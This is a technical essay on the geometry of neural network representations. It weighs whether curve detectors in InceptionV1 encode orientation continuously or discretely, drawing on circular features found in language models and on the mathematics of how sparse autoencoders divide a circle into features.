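A continuous path can also be very uneven. The vector might stay close to one point while the arc turns through 30 degrees, then move most of the way to the next point as the arc turns 2 more degrees. The network would then represent orientation almost as a set of categories, even though the path has no break. Barely visible changes to an arc do sometimes shift a curve neuron's response by several standard deviations.

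### What else the continuous reading has to show

A stronger test would measure the speed of the path as well as its continuity. Modell and colleagues show what even spacing would mean. Scale each activation vector to length 1 and suppose that, for nearby angles, the cosine similarity of two vectors depends only on the distance d between the angles:

cos-sim = h(d²)

Two vectors of length 1 with cosine similarity c are √(2 − 2c) apart. If the similarity between the vectors for two angles d apart is h(d²), a small turn d moves the vector by about √(−2h′(0)) × d. This factor is the same everywhere on the loop. Modell and colleagues prove that the length of any path along the loop equals this factor times the length of the matching path through the angles. On a flat circle with angles in radians, the factor is 1, so each turn of 10 degrees moves the vector by about 0.17. A researcher could test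 this by rotating an arc in equal steps and checking whether the activation vector moves the same distance each time.

Even spacing would be evidence for a continuous code, but separate detectors can also produce it if they are regularly spaced and overlap enough. Uneven spacing would also be hard to interpret, because a network might represent orientation as a continuous angle and still space common orientations farther apart.

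It would also matter whether any angles are special to the network. Olah and Batson's toy model suggests that special angles can appear even when the data have none. They took many input features, evenly spaced around a circle, and trained a small network to compress and reconstruct them. For each example they drew a random angle θ and a strength m, and set the input at angle φ to

m cos((φ − θ)/ℓ) if |φ − θ| ≤ 90ℓ degrees, and 0 otherwise

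The length scale ℓ controls how finely the network has to tell angles apart. With ℓ = 0.5, inputs up to 45 degrees away are active, similar to the range of neuron 379. No angle is special in the data, but Olah and Batson describe seeing "emergent discretization", where the network breaks the circle into discrete units. They wonder whether this is what researchers have meant by features all along. They also call the results extremely preliminary and suspect that the effect at the smallest length scale may come from a training failure.

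If the same thing happens in InceptionV1, the discrete and continuous readings would both be partly right, because orientation would vary continuously in the images but the network would have divided it up. To test this, researchers would need to intervene on the network and see whether the divisions affect what later layers do.

Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is purely statistical and involves no interventions. They also considered a definition based on computation, in which a subspace represents something if swapping its contents between two inputs always swaps the network's answer. They did not make this their main definition because it requires a particular set of tasks, and they wanted to discover features without choosing tasks first. That objection matters less for curves, because we already know which feature we want to test.

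Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* describes an experiment that tests for a continuous feature. In a model that predicts images of a car on a hill, the vectors for different positions of the car formed a string-like shape. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to it and moved the activations along the curve, and the car in the predicted image moved smoothly up and down the hill. The intermediate points on the curve evidently also represented car positions that the rest of the model could use.

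A similar experiment on mixed3b would set the curve part of an activation vector to g(20°), where no neuron's response peaks, and check whether later layers respond as they do to a real arc at 20 degrees. Testing points off the cone would be even more informative. If orientations are separate features, turning up the detectors for 0 and 180 degrees together should make later layers register two curves. If the network can represent only one angle at a time, that combination has no proper meaning, and on a flat circle the two vectors would cancel to zero.

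### When a curve flattens into a line

So far, every arc has had one orientation and the same radius. Real curves also vary in how tightly they bend, and a feature whose only value is an angle can't represent that variation.

Cammarata and colleagues' results for neuron 379 suggest that curves with the same orientation but different radii lie on different rays, so flatness can't be treated as low intensity. The neuron responds to a wider range of orientations when the arc is tightly bent, because a tight arc contains more orientations. If the other curve neurons behave the same way, a tight arc also activates more of a detector's neighbours. Suppose a gentle arc activates the best-matched neuron at 1 and its neighbour at 0.2, while a tight arc activates them at 1 and 0.5. No scaling turns (1, 0.2) into (1, 0.5), so the two arcs lie on different rays. Radius must then be a second variable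 alongside orientation, and the loop becomes a surface.

A smile-shaped curve and a frown-shaped curve both approach a horizontal line as they flatten. A straight line looks the same after a 180-degree rotation, so a surface that represented the stimuli faithfully would have to bring the points for θ and θ + 180 degrees together as the radius grows.

If we turn a slightly bent line through 180 degrees, it lies along its original axis but bends the other way. If we describe each such line by its direction and its amount of bend, with opposite signs for bends to opposite sides, half a turn restores the direction but reverses the sign. The set of these lines therefore forms a Möbius strip. This means that, near straight lines, there is no consistent way to separate which way a curve faces from how much it bends. Clearly bent arcs don't have this problem, and the arcs of each radius form an ordinary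 loop.

A flat circle represents a straight line poorly. Curve detectors respond partially to straight edges, and detectors for opposite orientations should respond to a line about equally. Their contributions to (cos θ, sin θ) would then cancel, giving the line the same representation as an empty patch of sky. Adding a coordinate for total intensity, so that g(θ) = (1, cos θ, sin θ), partly solves this because the first coordinate stays positive. Engels and colleagues describe a similar shape in language models, where the circles have an extra intensity direction and are best thought of as cones. Mixed3b needs an offset like this anyway, since its activations cannot be negative after ReLU and so cannot circle around zero. But with only these three coordinates, horizontal and vertical lines still have the same representation. To distinguish them, the network needs further coordinates that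 repeat every 180 degrees.

*Curve Detectors* points out that a line contains no curve orientations while a circle contains all of them. If a whole circle fits inside the patch that a detector sees, the curve there has every angle at once, not an unknown angle. Corners are awkward too. When Cammarata and colleagues drew sharp angles instead of arcs, a curve neuron responded along two separate bands of orientation, one for each side of the corner that could line up with the neuron's preferred curve.

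In these cases, the network would need an orientation profile at each position, recording the amount of curve evidence at every angle, instead of a single θ and r. A clean arc gives a profile with one peak, a plain line gives two low peaks on opposite sides, and a full circle gives the same value at every angle. The profile still varies continuously, and rotating the image still shifts it around the circle, but it can't be reduced to one angle.

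## Circular representations in language models and what carries over to curves

The best experimental evidence for continuous features comes from language models. Researchers have found loops and curved paths in these models' activations, and have moved activations along them to see how the output changes. A language model reads text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes an activation vector for each token at every layer, so the tools used on mixed3b work here too. The variables in these experiments, such as the day of the week or the number of characters in a line, only partly resemble curve orientation, which limits what we can conclude about curves.

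### Circles of days and months

Engels and colleagues defined irreducible features and built a method for finding them. They ran it on GPT-2 small (2019) and the larger Mistral 7B.

The method starts from a sparse autoencoder. Suppose a model stores the days of the week on a circle. Two dictionary directions could span the circle's plane, but then both would have to be active for almost every day. The sparsity penalty makes that expensive, so the autoencoder tends to learn many directions around the circle and to use only a few at a time. Neighbouring directions are similar, which means that a group of similar directions may be the pieces of one circle. The search has three steps:

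1. Group the dictionary's directions by cosine similarity.
2. Pick one group, run activation vectors through the autoencoder, and set every dictionary feature outside the group to zero. This leaves the part of each vector that the group reconstructs. Vectors that activate nothing in the group drop out.
3. Plot what is left along its principal components, the directions in which the points vary most, and look for a shape. The separability and mixture scores can do part of this work automatically.

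In GPT-2, the researchers sorted about 25,000 directions from layer 7 into 1,000 groups and inspected roughly half the groups. They found circles for the days of the week, the months and the years of the 20th century, each in calendar order. In layer 8 of Mistral 7B, they linked each of 65,536 directions to its two nearest neighbours and cut every link with a similarity below 0.5, which left about 2,700 groups. They inspected about 2,000 of these and found the days and months again, but nothing else that was clearly irreducible. In Llama 3 8B, they found the circles without clustering, by plotting the principal components of the model's activations on questions about days and months.

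The scores give the weekday circle only moderate support. In GPT-2, its mixture index is 0.475 and its separability index is 0.95 bits, both between the values for the reducible and irreducible test features. It stands out mainly for its rank among all 1,000 groups. When the researchers combined the two scores, days ranked 9th, years 15th and months 28th. They couldn't tell whether the other high-scoring groups had a meaning they had missed.

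The circles also have few points between the days or months. Engels and colleagues point out that the days sit at the corners of a heptagon, with nothing between them. Seven separate features arranged in order would look the same. In Mistral 7B, a few terms do fall in between, such as "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" between December and January.

The researchers gave Mistral phrases such as "very late on Tuesday" and "morning on Tuesday", then projected the layer 30 activations onto the plane that best fits the seven day names on their own. Phrases about early in a day shifted towards the day before, and phrases about late in a day shifted towards the day after.

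This is good evidence that positions between the days mean something, but it doesn't rule out separate features. Late on Tuesday is nearly Wednesday, so a model with one feature per day might activate both, and the sum of the two vectors would also lie between them. In this test, the researchers only plotted the positions, so we don't know whether Mistral uses the difference between Tuesday and late Tuesday.

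### Changing the day inside the model

Engels and colleagues tested the circles more directly by changing them while the model answered questions. The prompts had the form "Two days from Monday is" or "Four months from January is", with 49 combinations for days and 144 for months.

Llama 3 8B answered 29 of the day questions and 143 of the month questions correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125. GPT-2 answered 8 and 10, about what guessing would give. GPT-2 has the circles in its activations but can't do the task, so finding a circle in a model's activations does not show that the model calculates with it.

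For each layer, the researchers fitted a linear map from the first five principal components of the day token's activation vector to a point on a circle,

(cos(2πα/7), sin(2πα/7))

where α numbers the days from 0 to 6. To turn Monday into Thursday, they moved this point to Thursday's position. They replaced the rest of the vector with its average over all the prompts, so that no other trace of Monday could reach later layers. They then compared the model's scores for the old and new answers. These scores, called logits, determine the probability of each possible next token.

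In the early layers, moving the point changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation vector with one from a Thursday prompt. At layer 8 of Mistral, the new answer's logit was on average 2.58 above the old one's, which makes the new answer about 13 times as likely. When the researchers used the plane they found by clustering instead of one fitted to this task, the gap was 2.01. The plane from clustering also worked at layer 6, with a gap of 2.32, whereas the fitted plane from layer 8 had almost no effect there. This suggests that clustering found something the model uses in several layers.

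They also moved the point off the circle, trying 100 angles at distances from 0 to 2 from the centre, and concluded that Mistral reads the day from the angle. But they recorded only the day with the highest score, so every angle had to produce one of seven answers. These results can't distinguish whether a point a third of the way from Monday to Tuesday represents late Monday or is just an inaccurate representation of Monday.

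The later paper *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B adds six months to August by treating August as 8, adding 6 to get 14, and then converting 14 to February. This complicates the idea that models calculate with these circles, since adding six months on a circle would mean rotating half a turn.

They showed this by transplanting part of the model's internal state at layer 18 from a question about months into an ordinary addition problem. The model then tended to output the sum, such as 14, and never a month. In 63% of the cases where the model had answered the month question wrongly, the transplant still produced the correct sum. The month's name had a circular representation in every layer. At the final token, where the model works out the answer, the researchers could not reliably find a circle until layers 22 to 25, although the answer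 had begun to emerge there by layer 18.

The two sets of results are compatible. Engels and colleagues changed the circle at the token that names the day, which changes the day the model represents. Later layers could convert that day to a number before doing arithmetic. So a model can store a value on a circle without using the circle's geometry to calculate, and the same could be true of curve orientation in InceptionV1.

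### Counting characters in a line

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) studies a case where the model does seem to use the geometry. Text often has a fixed line width, and a model that predicts such text has to predict when a new line starts. To do this, it must count the characters so far in the current line, infer the width from earlier lines, and determine whether the next word will fit. The input consists only of tokens, so it doesn't include these counts.

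Gurnee and colleagues studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's language models, on prose they had wrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters. Using a dictionary of 10 million features, they found ten that track the position in the line. Each responds to a range of character counts, and for most counts two are active at once. For example, one feature fires from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. The ranges get wider as the count rises. They compare these features to the curve detectors of vision models because both cover a continuous variable with overlapping responses.

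They then averaged the activation vectors for each count from 1 to 150. Six dimensions capture 95% of the variation among these averages, which lie along a twisting curve. The ten dictionary features alone reproduce the curve closely, with slight kinks near each feature's direction.

The model stores the count along a curve that bends through six dimensions, although a linear formula can also predict the count from the activations very well (R² = 0.985). The curve is a compromise between a straight line and a separate dimension for each count. On a line, 150 counts would either be too close together to distinguish or would need some very large activations. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would take 150 dimensions.

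The compromise has a side effect that Gurnee and colleagues call ringing. Ideally, the vector for one count would resemble those for nearby counts and be perpendicular to all the others. With few dimensions this is impossible, and the similarity between two vectors rises and falls as the counts move apart. It is easiest to see on a circle. If the similarity depends only on the angle Δ between two values, we can write it as a sum of cosine waves. Five dimensions have room for a constant and two waves, and if the five dimensions carry equal weight, the similarity is

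(1 + 2 cos Δ + 2 cos 2Δ) / 5

This is 1 when Δ = 0, falls to 0 at 72 degrees and −0.25 at about 104 degrees, then rises to 0.2 at 180 degrees. A narrower peak would need more waves, and each added wave takes two more dimensions. The path looks rippled when we plot it in three dimensions.

According to Gurnee and colleagues, Olah predicted similar ripples in InceptionV1, and Gorton later observed them among its curve features. This similarity doesn't favour the continuous reading, because any ordered family squeezed into a few dimensions can show ripples, even if its features are discrete. Gurnee and colleagues also produced ripples in a simulation of 100 separate points on a sphere, in which each point attracted its neighbours and repelled the rest.

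Two experiments tested whether the model uses the six-dimensional space. In the first, the researchers erased the space, and the model's predictions got much worse only where a new line was due. The second used a passage with a limit of 50 characters per line, in which the last line had 42 characters and the next word was "aluminum". The researchers swapped in the average vector for other character counts. Altering just the six dimensions changed whether the model started a new line.

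Claude 3.5 Haiku detects that a line is nearly full using some of its attention heads, components that compare the vector at the current token with those at earlier tokens. These heads apply a linear map that shifts the curve of character counts relative to the curve of line widths. Each count then lines up with a slightly larger width, so the match is strongest just before the limit. The same map works for every width. Several heads use different shifts, and together they give a precise estimate of the space left.

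A single map that moves every count along the curve by a similar amount is better evidence for a continuous variable than the swaps are. Swapping the vector for 42 with the vector for 35 shows that both vectors have a meaning, which would also be true if they were separate features. The single map shows that the weights preserve the order and spacing of all the counts. For most winding curves, no linear map slides the curve along itself, so the shape of this one matters to the computation.

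Gurnee and colleagues still regard the ten features and the curve as dual descriptions of the same thing. We can list the active features and how each affects the next, or we can give a position on the curve and say how the heads shift it. They think both descriptions are true, apart from small reconstruction errors, but that the discrete one carries a "complexity tax" because it breaks one simple operation into many interactions. They also credit the discovery to the features, since their first attempt, without a dictionary, made little progress because they didn't know which quantities to look for.

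### Steering along a curved path

If a model represents a variable along a curve, moving the activations along that curve should change the output smoothly, while moving them in a straight line between two points on the curve should not. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues tested this in Llama 3.1 8B in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026).

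For weekdays, they asked questions such as "What is four days after Monday?" and averaged the layer 28 activations for all questions with the same answer. They drew a smooth closed curve through the seven averages. They did the same with the model's output probabilities, which also form a loop, because the model gives most of its probability to the right day and some of the rest to its neighbours. They then moved the activations from one day to another in 50 steps, either along the curve or straight across, and measured how far the output p strayed from the nearest natural output q:

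distance = −log Σᵢ √(pᵢ qᵢ)

This distance is zero when the two distributions are identical. The researchers added it up along each route. They repeated the experiment with months, letters of the alphabet and people's ages.

| Variable | Total deviation along the curve | Total deviation on the straight route |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
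| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

On average, the straight route strayed 2.8 times as far as the curved one. Along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the output passed through Tuesday and Wednesday in order. Along straight routes, probability jumped between non-adjacent days, and unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any day.

These effects are large, but they support the continuous reading less than they seem to. The curve from Monday to Thursday passes through the average vectors for Tuesday and Wednesday, where the output is bound to look natural, while the straight route skips them. A closer test would compare the smooth curve with short straight segments from each day to the next, since both pass through the same average vectors and differ only in between. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) also points out that the method fixes the shape of the concept before fitting. The researchers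 specified that the days form a loop, so the method did not discover it.

The jumps on the straight route suggest separate directions for each day, or a loop that bends through many dimensions, more than a flat circle. If the days lay on a flat circle and the model read only the angle, the line from Monday to Thursday would still pass through the angles for Tuesday and Wednesday, and the model would name them in order. If each day had its own direction, a mixture of Monday and Thursday would raise only those two days. The jumps are less surprising at layer 28 of a 32-layer model, where the activations are close to an output that has a separate token for each day.

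Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse, so that they did not have to choose a path through activation space in advance. They specified a smooth series of outputs and searched for activations that would produce it. For weekdays, the fitted curve accounted for the resulting path with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line. The match was weaker for ages, with an R² of 0.47 for the curve and 0.24 for the line. Producing natural intermediate outputs therefore seems to require something like the curved path.

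The car-on-a-hill experiment comes closer to vision because its model works with images. When the researchers moved the activations in a straight line between two car positions, the predicted image showed a blurred car that then jumped to its destination. The model's activations also form a closed loop, although the car's positions do not, because the activations for the wall at one end and the goal at the other are close together. A closed loop in activation space therefore doesn't guarantee that the underlying variable is circular.

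In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) got a similar result with a variable whose values have no names. They gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of numbers drawn from a normal distribution, and the model learned to predict numbers with about the right mean and spread. Its activations for means between 300 and 700 lay along a curve. When they moved the activations in a straight line from 300 towards 700, the predicted mean reached 500 but the spread grew far too large. Moving along the curve kept the spread much closer to its correct value.

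The same study shows that a model's activations can leave such a curve without intervention. When the mean of the numbers in the list jumped from 300 to 700, the predicted mean soon followed, but the predicted spread widened and took about 300 tokens to recover. The model was presumably uncertain which numbers to expect. A blurred or ambiguous curve in an image might similarly produce activations away from the loop in an image network, and it would be a mistake to dismiss them as meaningless.

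### Where curves differ

The main difference between the two cases is the input. A language model receives "Monday" and "Tuesday" as separate tokens and could give them unrelated vectors. When it places the days in order around a circle, with "very late on Monday" between Monday and Tuesday, it has learned a structure that the tokens did not force on it. For curves, the same finding is close to automatic, because any network's activations trace an unbroken loop as an arc makes a full turn.

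Even with a continuous input, the loop could span hundreds of dimensions. Fel and colleagues report that a few harmonics account for most of the curve family's loop in InceptionV1. This low dimensionality is comparable to finding 150 character counts in six dimensions, and it is more informative about the network than the absence of gaps.

Text mentions "Tuesday" far more often than any moment between Tuesday and Wednesday, so a language model rarely needs to represent the days as anything but seven values. Photographs, however, contain curves at every angle, so a network trained on them has to handle the orientations in between, whether with a continuous code or with overlapping detectors.

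The discrete reading also has more support in InceptionV1 than in the language models. The ten character-count features come from a dictionary, and nobody has shown that the model processes their directions differently from neighbouring ones. InceptionV1 does process the curve neurons' directions differently, because ReLU acts on each neuron separately. We therefore can't assume that a continuous description can replace one based on separate curve neurons just because it simplifies the account of Claude's character counting.

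The language experiments also assume that the variable has one value at a time. A token has one position in its line, and "Monday" names one day. An image patch may instead need a whole orientation profile. Steering an activation along a path makes sense only if the activation starts at one point on it, so any steering experiment on curves would have to begin with clean, single arcs.

Radius might be easier to handle. Wurgaft and colleagues taught Llama a made-up 5 by 5 grid of words in the prompt, then moved the activations along one axis of the grid with little effect on the other coordinate. If curve orientation and radius form a surface in mixed3b, an experimenter could try the same method to change one without changing the other.

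The causal tests are harder to carry over to curves. In the Llama experiments, the model's answer was a day, a month or an age, so the researchers could check the effect of each step by reading the output. InceptionV1 outputs object categories, not angles. Turning one curve by 20 degrees may not affect whether the network classifies the image as a husky, and if it does, there is no natural scale for measuring the change. An experimenter would have to measure the responses of later layers instead. Wurgaft and colleagues leave this kind of intermediate variable to future work, giving the example of an image model that infers an object's shape in order to predict its weight.

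The existing causal evidence for curves comes from the hand-built neurons in *Curve Circuits*. These support an account of how InceptionV1 produces its curve neurons, but they do not show how later layers use them. No one has yet intervened on the network by moving its activations around the loop.

The language results offer limited help in deciding how many curve features there are. Gurnee and colleagues found that dictionaries of different sizes divided the character counts into very similar ranges, which suggests that the division into ten features is not entirely arbitrary. Some extra features appeared, but they covered the same range of counts and differed in the line widths they responded to most strongly. The researchers suspect that the start of the line anchors the arrangement, since every count begins at zero. A circle of orientations has no starting point. Horizontal and vertical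 edges might serve as anchors if they are common enough in photographs, but otherwise there is no obvious reason for a dictionary to place a curve feature at 0 degrees rather than 10.

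## How a sparse dictionary divides a circle into pieces

A sparse autoencoder has to rebuild activation vectors from fixed directions, so it divides even a smooth circle into separate features, each tuned to a small range of angles. For a circle, we can calculate how much each extra direction improves the reconstruction. The result shows what determines the number of pieces, and why finding many curve features in a dictionary is only weak evidence that the network represents orientation as separate features.

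### The cost of covering a circle

The simplest continuous feature is g(θ) = (cos θ, sin θ), with an intensity of 1 and all angles equally common. The dictionary has N directions of length 1, evenly spaced around the circle. We first assume that only one direction can be active at a time.

Let φ be the angle between a point on the circle and the nearest direction. The best copy of the point along that direction has length cos φ, and the part left over has length sin φ, so the squared error is sin² φ. The angle φ is never more than half the gap between directions, which is π/N in radians. Averaging over the circle gives

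mean squared error = ½ (1 − sin(2π/N) / (2π/N))

Each point has a squared length of 1, so this is also the share of the signal that the copy misses.

Now let two neighbouring directions be active together. If they are α = 2π/N apart and we measure φ from the first one, the activations

f₁ = sin(α − φ) / sin α and f₂ = sin φ / sin α

reproduce the point exactly. The error is zero, but the sparsity penalty depends on the sum of the activations, which averages

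mean of f₁ + f₂ = tan(π/N) / (π/N)

This sum can't fall below 1, because unit-length directions whose weights total less than 1 can't add up to a vector of length 1.

| Directions | Spacing | Error with one active | Total activation with two active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90° | 18% | 1.27 |
| 8 | 45° | 5.0% | 1.05 |
| 16 | 22.5° | 1.3% | 1.01 |
| 32 | 11.25° | 0.3% | 1.003 |

Each extra direction lowers the loss in both cases, but by less than the one before. For large N, the error and the excess activation are both close to π²/(3N²), so doubling the number of directions cuts them to about a quarter, but no finite number brings them to zero. The directions also have no preferred starting point, since rotating the whole set by, say, 10 degrees doesn't change the loss.

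A trained autoencoder can't quite achieve these figures, because its encoder is too simple. A standard one computes each activation by taking a weighted sum of x, adding a constant and applying ReLU. On the unit circle, a weighted sum is a cosine wave, so the activation has the form

f = max(0, A cos φ − c)

where φ is now the angle from the feature's preferred orientation. This is a rounded bump, whereas the exact code for two neighbours usually rises to a sharp point. (With four directions the two shapes coincide.) So an autoencoder trained on a featureless circle will produce smooth, overlapping tuning curves much like those of curve detectors.

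Theoretical neuroscientists reached a similar result in a different way. Sengupta, Pehlevan and colleagues (2018) showed in *Manifold-Tiling Localized Receptive Fields Are Optimal in Similarity-Preserving Neural Networks* that tiling can be the best solution for a network that has to give similar outputs to similar inputs. The network's outputs can't be negative, and two nonnegative outputs are perpendicular only if no unit is active in both. Inputs far apart on the circle therefore have to use different units, so each unit responds to a limited range of angles. *Neuroscience-inspired online unsupervised learning algorithms* (2019) gives the solution for a circle when there are very many units. Each response is a cosine of the angle, cut off at zero, which is the same kind of bump as the encoder's. Fel and colleagues point out that the optimality result covers a single continuous shape, whereas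 an activation vector is presumably a sum of several.

Simulations of such networks behave as the theory predicts. *A Spiking Neural Network with Local Learning Rules* (2019) describes a network of 100 units trained on 71 photographs of a shoe, each turned 5 degrees further than the last. Each unit came to respond near particular angles, and together the units covered the rotation. *Flexible Online Representation Learning Based on Similarity Matching* (2026) applied a related algorithm to points around a ring and to four separate clusters at the ring's edge. The units developed localised responses in both cases. We should therefore expect localised tuning from either a continuous circle or a handful of discrete groups.

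### How many pieces a larger dictionary makes

Researchers often trace the idea of feature splitting to *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), in which Trenton Bricken and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to decompose a language model. When a dictionary grows, several narrower features can replace one broad feature. A feature for dogs might split into features for breeds because dogs come in breeds, while a feature for curves between 0 and 90 degrees might split into two halves only because that lowers the loss.

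Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, asked when a growing dictionary would keep adding directions to one continuous shape instead of finding new features. They treat training as the division of a fixed supply of directions. Feature i occurs in a fraction pᵢ of the activation vectors, and Lᵢ(nᵢ) is the average loss on it when it has nᵢ directions. The best dictionary of size T minimises

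Σᵢ pᵢ Lᵢ(nᵢ), with Σᵢ nᵢ = T

This assumes that each direction belongs to only one feature and that different features occupy perpendicular subspaces. Michaud and colleagues accept that real features violate these assumptions.

A discrete feature of strength 1 contributes a loss of 1 if the dictionary has no direction for it and λ if it has one. A second direction for the same feature doesn't reduce the loss further. If all features were discrete, a larger dictionary would add rarer ones in order of frequency.

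A circle differs from a discrete feature because each extra direction still reduces the loss slightly. Suppose λ = 0.1 and the dictionary uses the exact two-neighbour code. Going from eight directions to nine then reduces the loss by about 0.0012 each time the circle occurs, and going from nine to ten reduces it by about 0.0008. Giving a direction to a discrete feature that occurs a thousandth as often would reduce the loss by 0.9 each time that feature occurs, or 0.0009 per occurrence of the circle. So the circle gets nine directions and the next one goes to the discrete feature. If the discrete feature occurred a millionth as often as the circle, the circle would get about 90.

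In this model, the number of pieces depends on how common the circle is, how rare the competing features are and how large λ is. None of these describes how the network represents the circle. The number grows slowly, as the cube root of the ratio of the circle's frequency to that of the competing features. Michaud and colleagues assume that the frequency of the i-th most common feature falls as i^−(1+α), and in one simulation they set α = 0.5. With that value, a dictionary four times as large includes features eight times as rare, and the circle gets twice as many pieces.

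Other shapes could absorb far more. Michaud and colleagues assume that the loss on a shape with n directions falls as n^−β. When β is below α, the number of features that the dictionary finds grows only as

T^((1+β)/(1+α))

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, a dictionary ten times as large would find only about five times as many features. In one simulation, a dictionary of 100 million directions found only 3 million features because most of the directions went to a single very common shape with a small β. A lone circle doesn't cause this problem, because its excess loss falls as 1/N², which corresponds to β = 2.

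The researchers also trained real autoencoders on artificial shapes. For a circle, they show results with 4, 8 and 24 features and report that the loss can keep improving until there are dozens of features. For hollow spheres in six to eight dimensions, the loss was still falling at 10,000 features, with β around 0.05.

When they then let the intensity vary, so that points lay anywhere between 0.5 and 2 from the centre, the loss instead levelled off after about 2d features, where d is the number of dimensions that the shape occupies. They suggest that the autoencoder had learned a set of axes, with one feature for each axis's positive half and one for its negative half, which makes four features for a flat circle.

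This is the strongest evidence that tiling may have a natural limit, and it matters for curves because their intensity varies widely in photographs. But the limit probably comes from the encoder, since more directions still give a lower loss at every intensity. A narrow bump needs a cutoff c above zero. Doubling the intensity then more than doubles the activation and widens the bump, so a code that works at one intensity fails at another. With c = 0, every bump is 180 degrees wide, which suits exactly four directions.

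Michaud and colleagues found the limit in autoencoders that use ReLU and in ones that use JumpReLU, which sets values below a learned threshold to zero. An autoencoder that keeps only the k largest activations shouldn't have the same problem, since doubling every value doesn't change their order. Michaud and colleagues aren't sure what happens when a loop ripples through many extra dimensions, as the curve family's loop may.

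One dictionary of 7,680 directions was trained on InceptionV1 itself, using all 480 neurons of the mixed3b layer. A meaningful fraction of the directions had a very close neighbour. Tiling a circle would produce this pattern, since 32 directions spaced evenly around a circle each have a cosine similarity of 0.98 with their nearest neighbours.

Duplicate features would also produce close pairs. If two features have identical directions, splitting an activation between them changes neither the reconstruction nor the sparsity penalty, so training does little to remove the duplicate. Michaud and colleagues raise this possibility, and they don't identify which of the close pairs respond to curves. Showing the network drawn arcs could distinguish the two cases, because duplicates would peak at the same angle, while features that divide the circle would peak at slightly different ones.

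Close pairs of features can be misleading. In dictionaries for the language model Gemma 2 2B, most features had no near-identical neighbour, but a few dozen in some dictionaries did. When the researchers examined these features in one dictionary, every nearest neighbour was dead, meaning that it never became active across more than 250 million tokens.

### Capture, shattering and dilution

Tiling isn't the only way for a dictionary to reproduce a circle. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, contrast it with a global solution, in which a small fixed group of directions rebuilds the whole shape. In their definition, a dictionary captures a shape to precision ε if there is a group S of directions such that

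‖x − Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ‖ ≤ ε for every x on the shape, with i running only over S

and S has no more members than the shape has dimensions. A flat circle spans two dimensions, so two directions should be enough. (A circle centred on zero actually needs at least three when activations can't be negative.) In this solution, the features work as coordinates. No single one stands for an angle, and we have to read them together.

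In the local solution, different features cover different parts of the shape. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish two versions. In shattering, each part has its own feature, and few features are active together. In dilution, several features cover each part and their ranges overlap heavily, so there are many more features than dimensions. Shattering resembles the one-direction code for the circle, while dilution is messier than anything in the calculation.

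They prove that a dictionary will capture a shape if it contains k directions that span the shape's k dimensions, its reconstructions are accurate, and the cosine similarity between any two of its directions is below 1/(2k − 1) in absolute value. For a flat circle, that limit is 1/3. Eight directions spaced evenly around a circle already exceed it, because neighbours have a similarity of 0.71. The theorem also assumes an ideal procedure for choosing activations, which a trained encoder only approximates. It shows that capture is possible, but not that training will achieve it.

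To see what training finds, Bhalla and colleagues built artificial data from 48 shapes of eight types, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips. Each data point was the sum of points from four shapes in a 128-dimensional space. They trained dictionaries of 512 directions and varied the number k that could be active at once from 3 to 25. When k was very low, the dictionaries used the same features for unrelated shapes and broke individual shapes into fragments. They captured the shapes best near k = 4. At high k, many redundant features became active for each point.

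A sparse dictionary can represent the same circle as a small set of coordinates or as many overlapping detectors, depending on a setting the researcher chooses. We know the circle in this experiment is continuous because the researchers constructed it that way.

They then studied nine variables in Llama 3.1 8B, including temperature, colour, age, the days of the week and the years. They trained five kinds of autoencoder on layer 19, with 32,768 or 65,536 directions. For each variable, they added features one at a time, starting with the most useful, and measured how much of the variable's shape these features could rebuild. The reconstruction kept improving well after the number of features exceeded the number of dimensions the shape occupied. None of the dictionaries captured the shapes compactly, and Bhalla and colleagues conclude that current autoencoders operate in the diluted regime.

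The borders between pieces also depended on the type of autoencoder. For the days of the week, the researchers sampled points in the space around the shape and coloured each one by its most active feature. Autoencoders that keep the k largest activations divided the space by angle, while those with the standard penalty divided it with straight boundaries. If each day had its own region in the model, we would hope to see the same regions whichever autoencoder we used.

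These results apply to curves only by analogy. Bhalla and colleagues chose variables they expected to be continuous and wrote prompts that varied along them. They leave open whether the shapes in real activations are manifolds in the strict mathematical sense. Fel and colleagues go further and call the tiling of curve detectors "the predictable optimum of a mismatched prior". The mismatched prior is the ordinary sparsity constraint. It penalises each active direction, so it favours many narrow features over a few that are always active together, as with the weekday circle. Their argument is sound if orientation is continuous, which they assume.

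### Putting the pieces back together

If a dictionary has split a shape across several features, we might be able to recover the shape by grouping those features. Engels and colleagues grouped directions with high cosine similarity, but Bhalla and colleagues argue that it is better to group features by when they activate. With eight evenly spaced directions on a circle, neighbours have a cosine similarity of 0.71, but directions a quarter turn apart have a similarity of 0 and opposite ones −1. A method that compares all pairs could therefore miss that the directions belong to the same circle, though one that links each direction to its nearest neighbours could still connect them all.

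Their alternative ignores the directions and looks only at which features are on. It sets sᵢ to 1 when feature i is active and to −1 otherwise, and fits an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets:

p(s) ∝ exp( Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σ hᵢ sᵢ )

where the first sum runs over all pairs of features. The number hᵢ accounts for how often a feature is active overall, and Jᵢⱼ measures how strongly two features are linked once we allow for all the others. A positive J means that they tend to be active together, and a negative J that they tend to exclude each other. Both count as evidence of belonging to one shape. Capture should give mostly positive links, shattering mostly negative ones and dilution a mixture.

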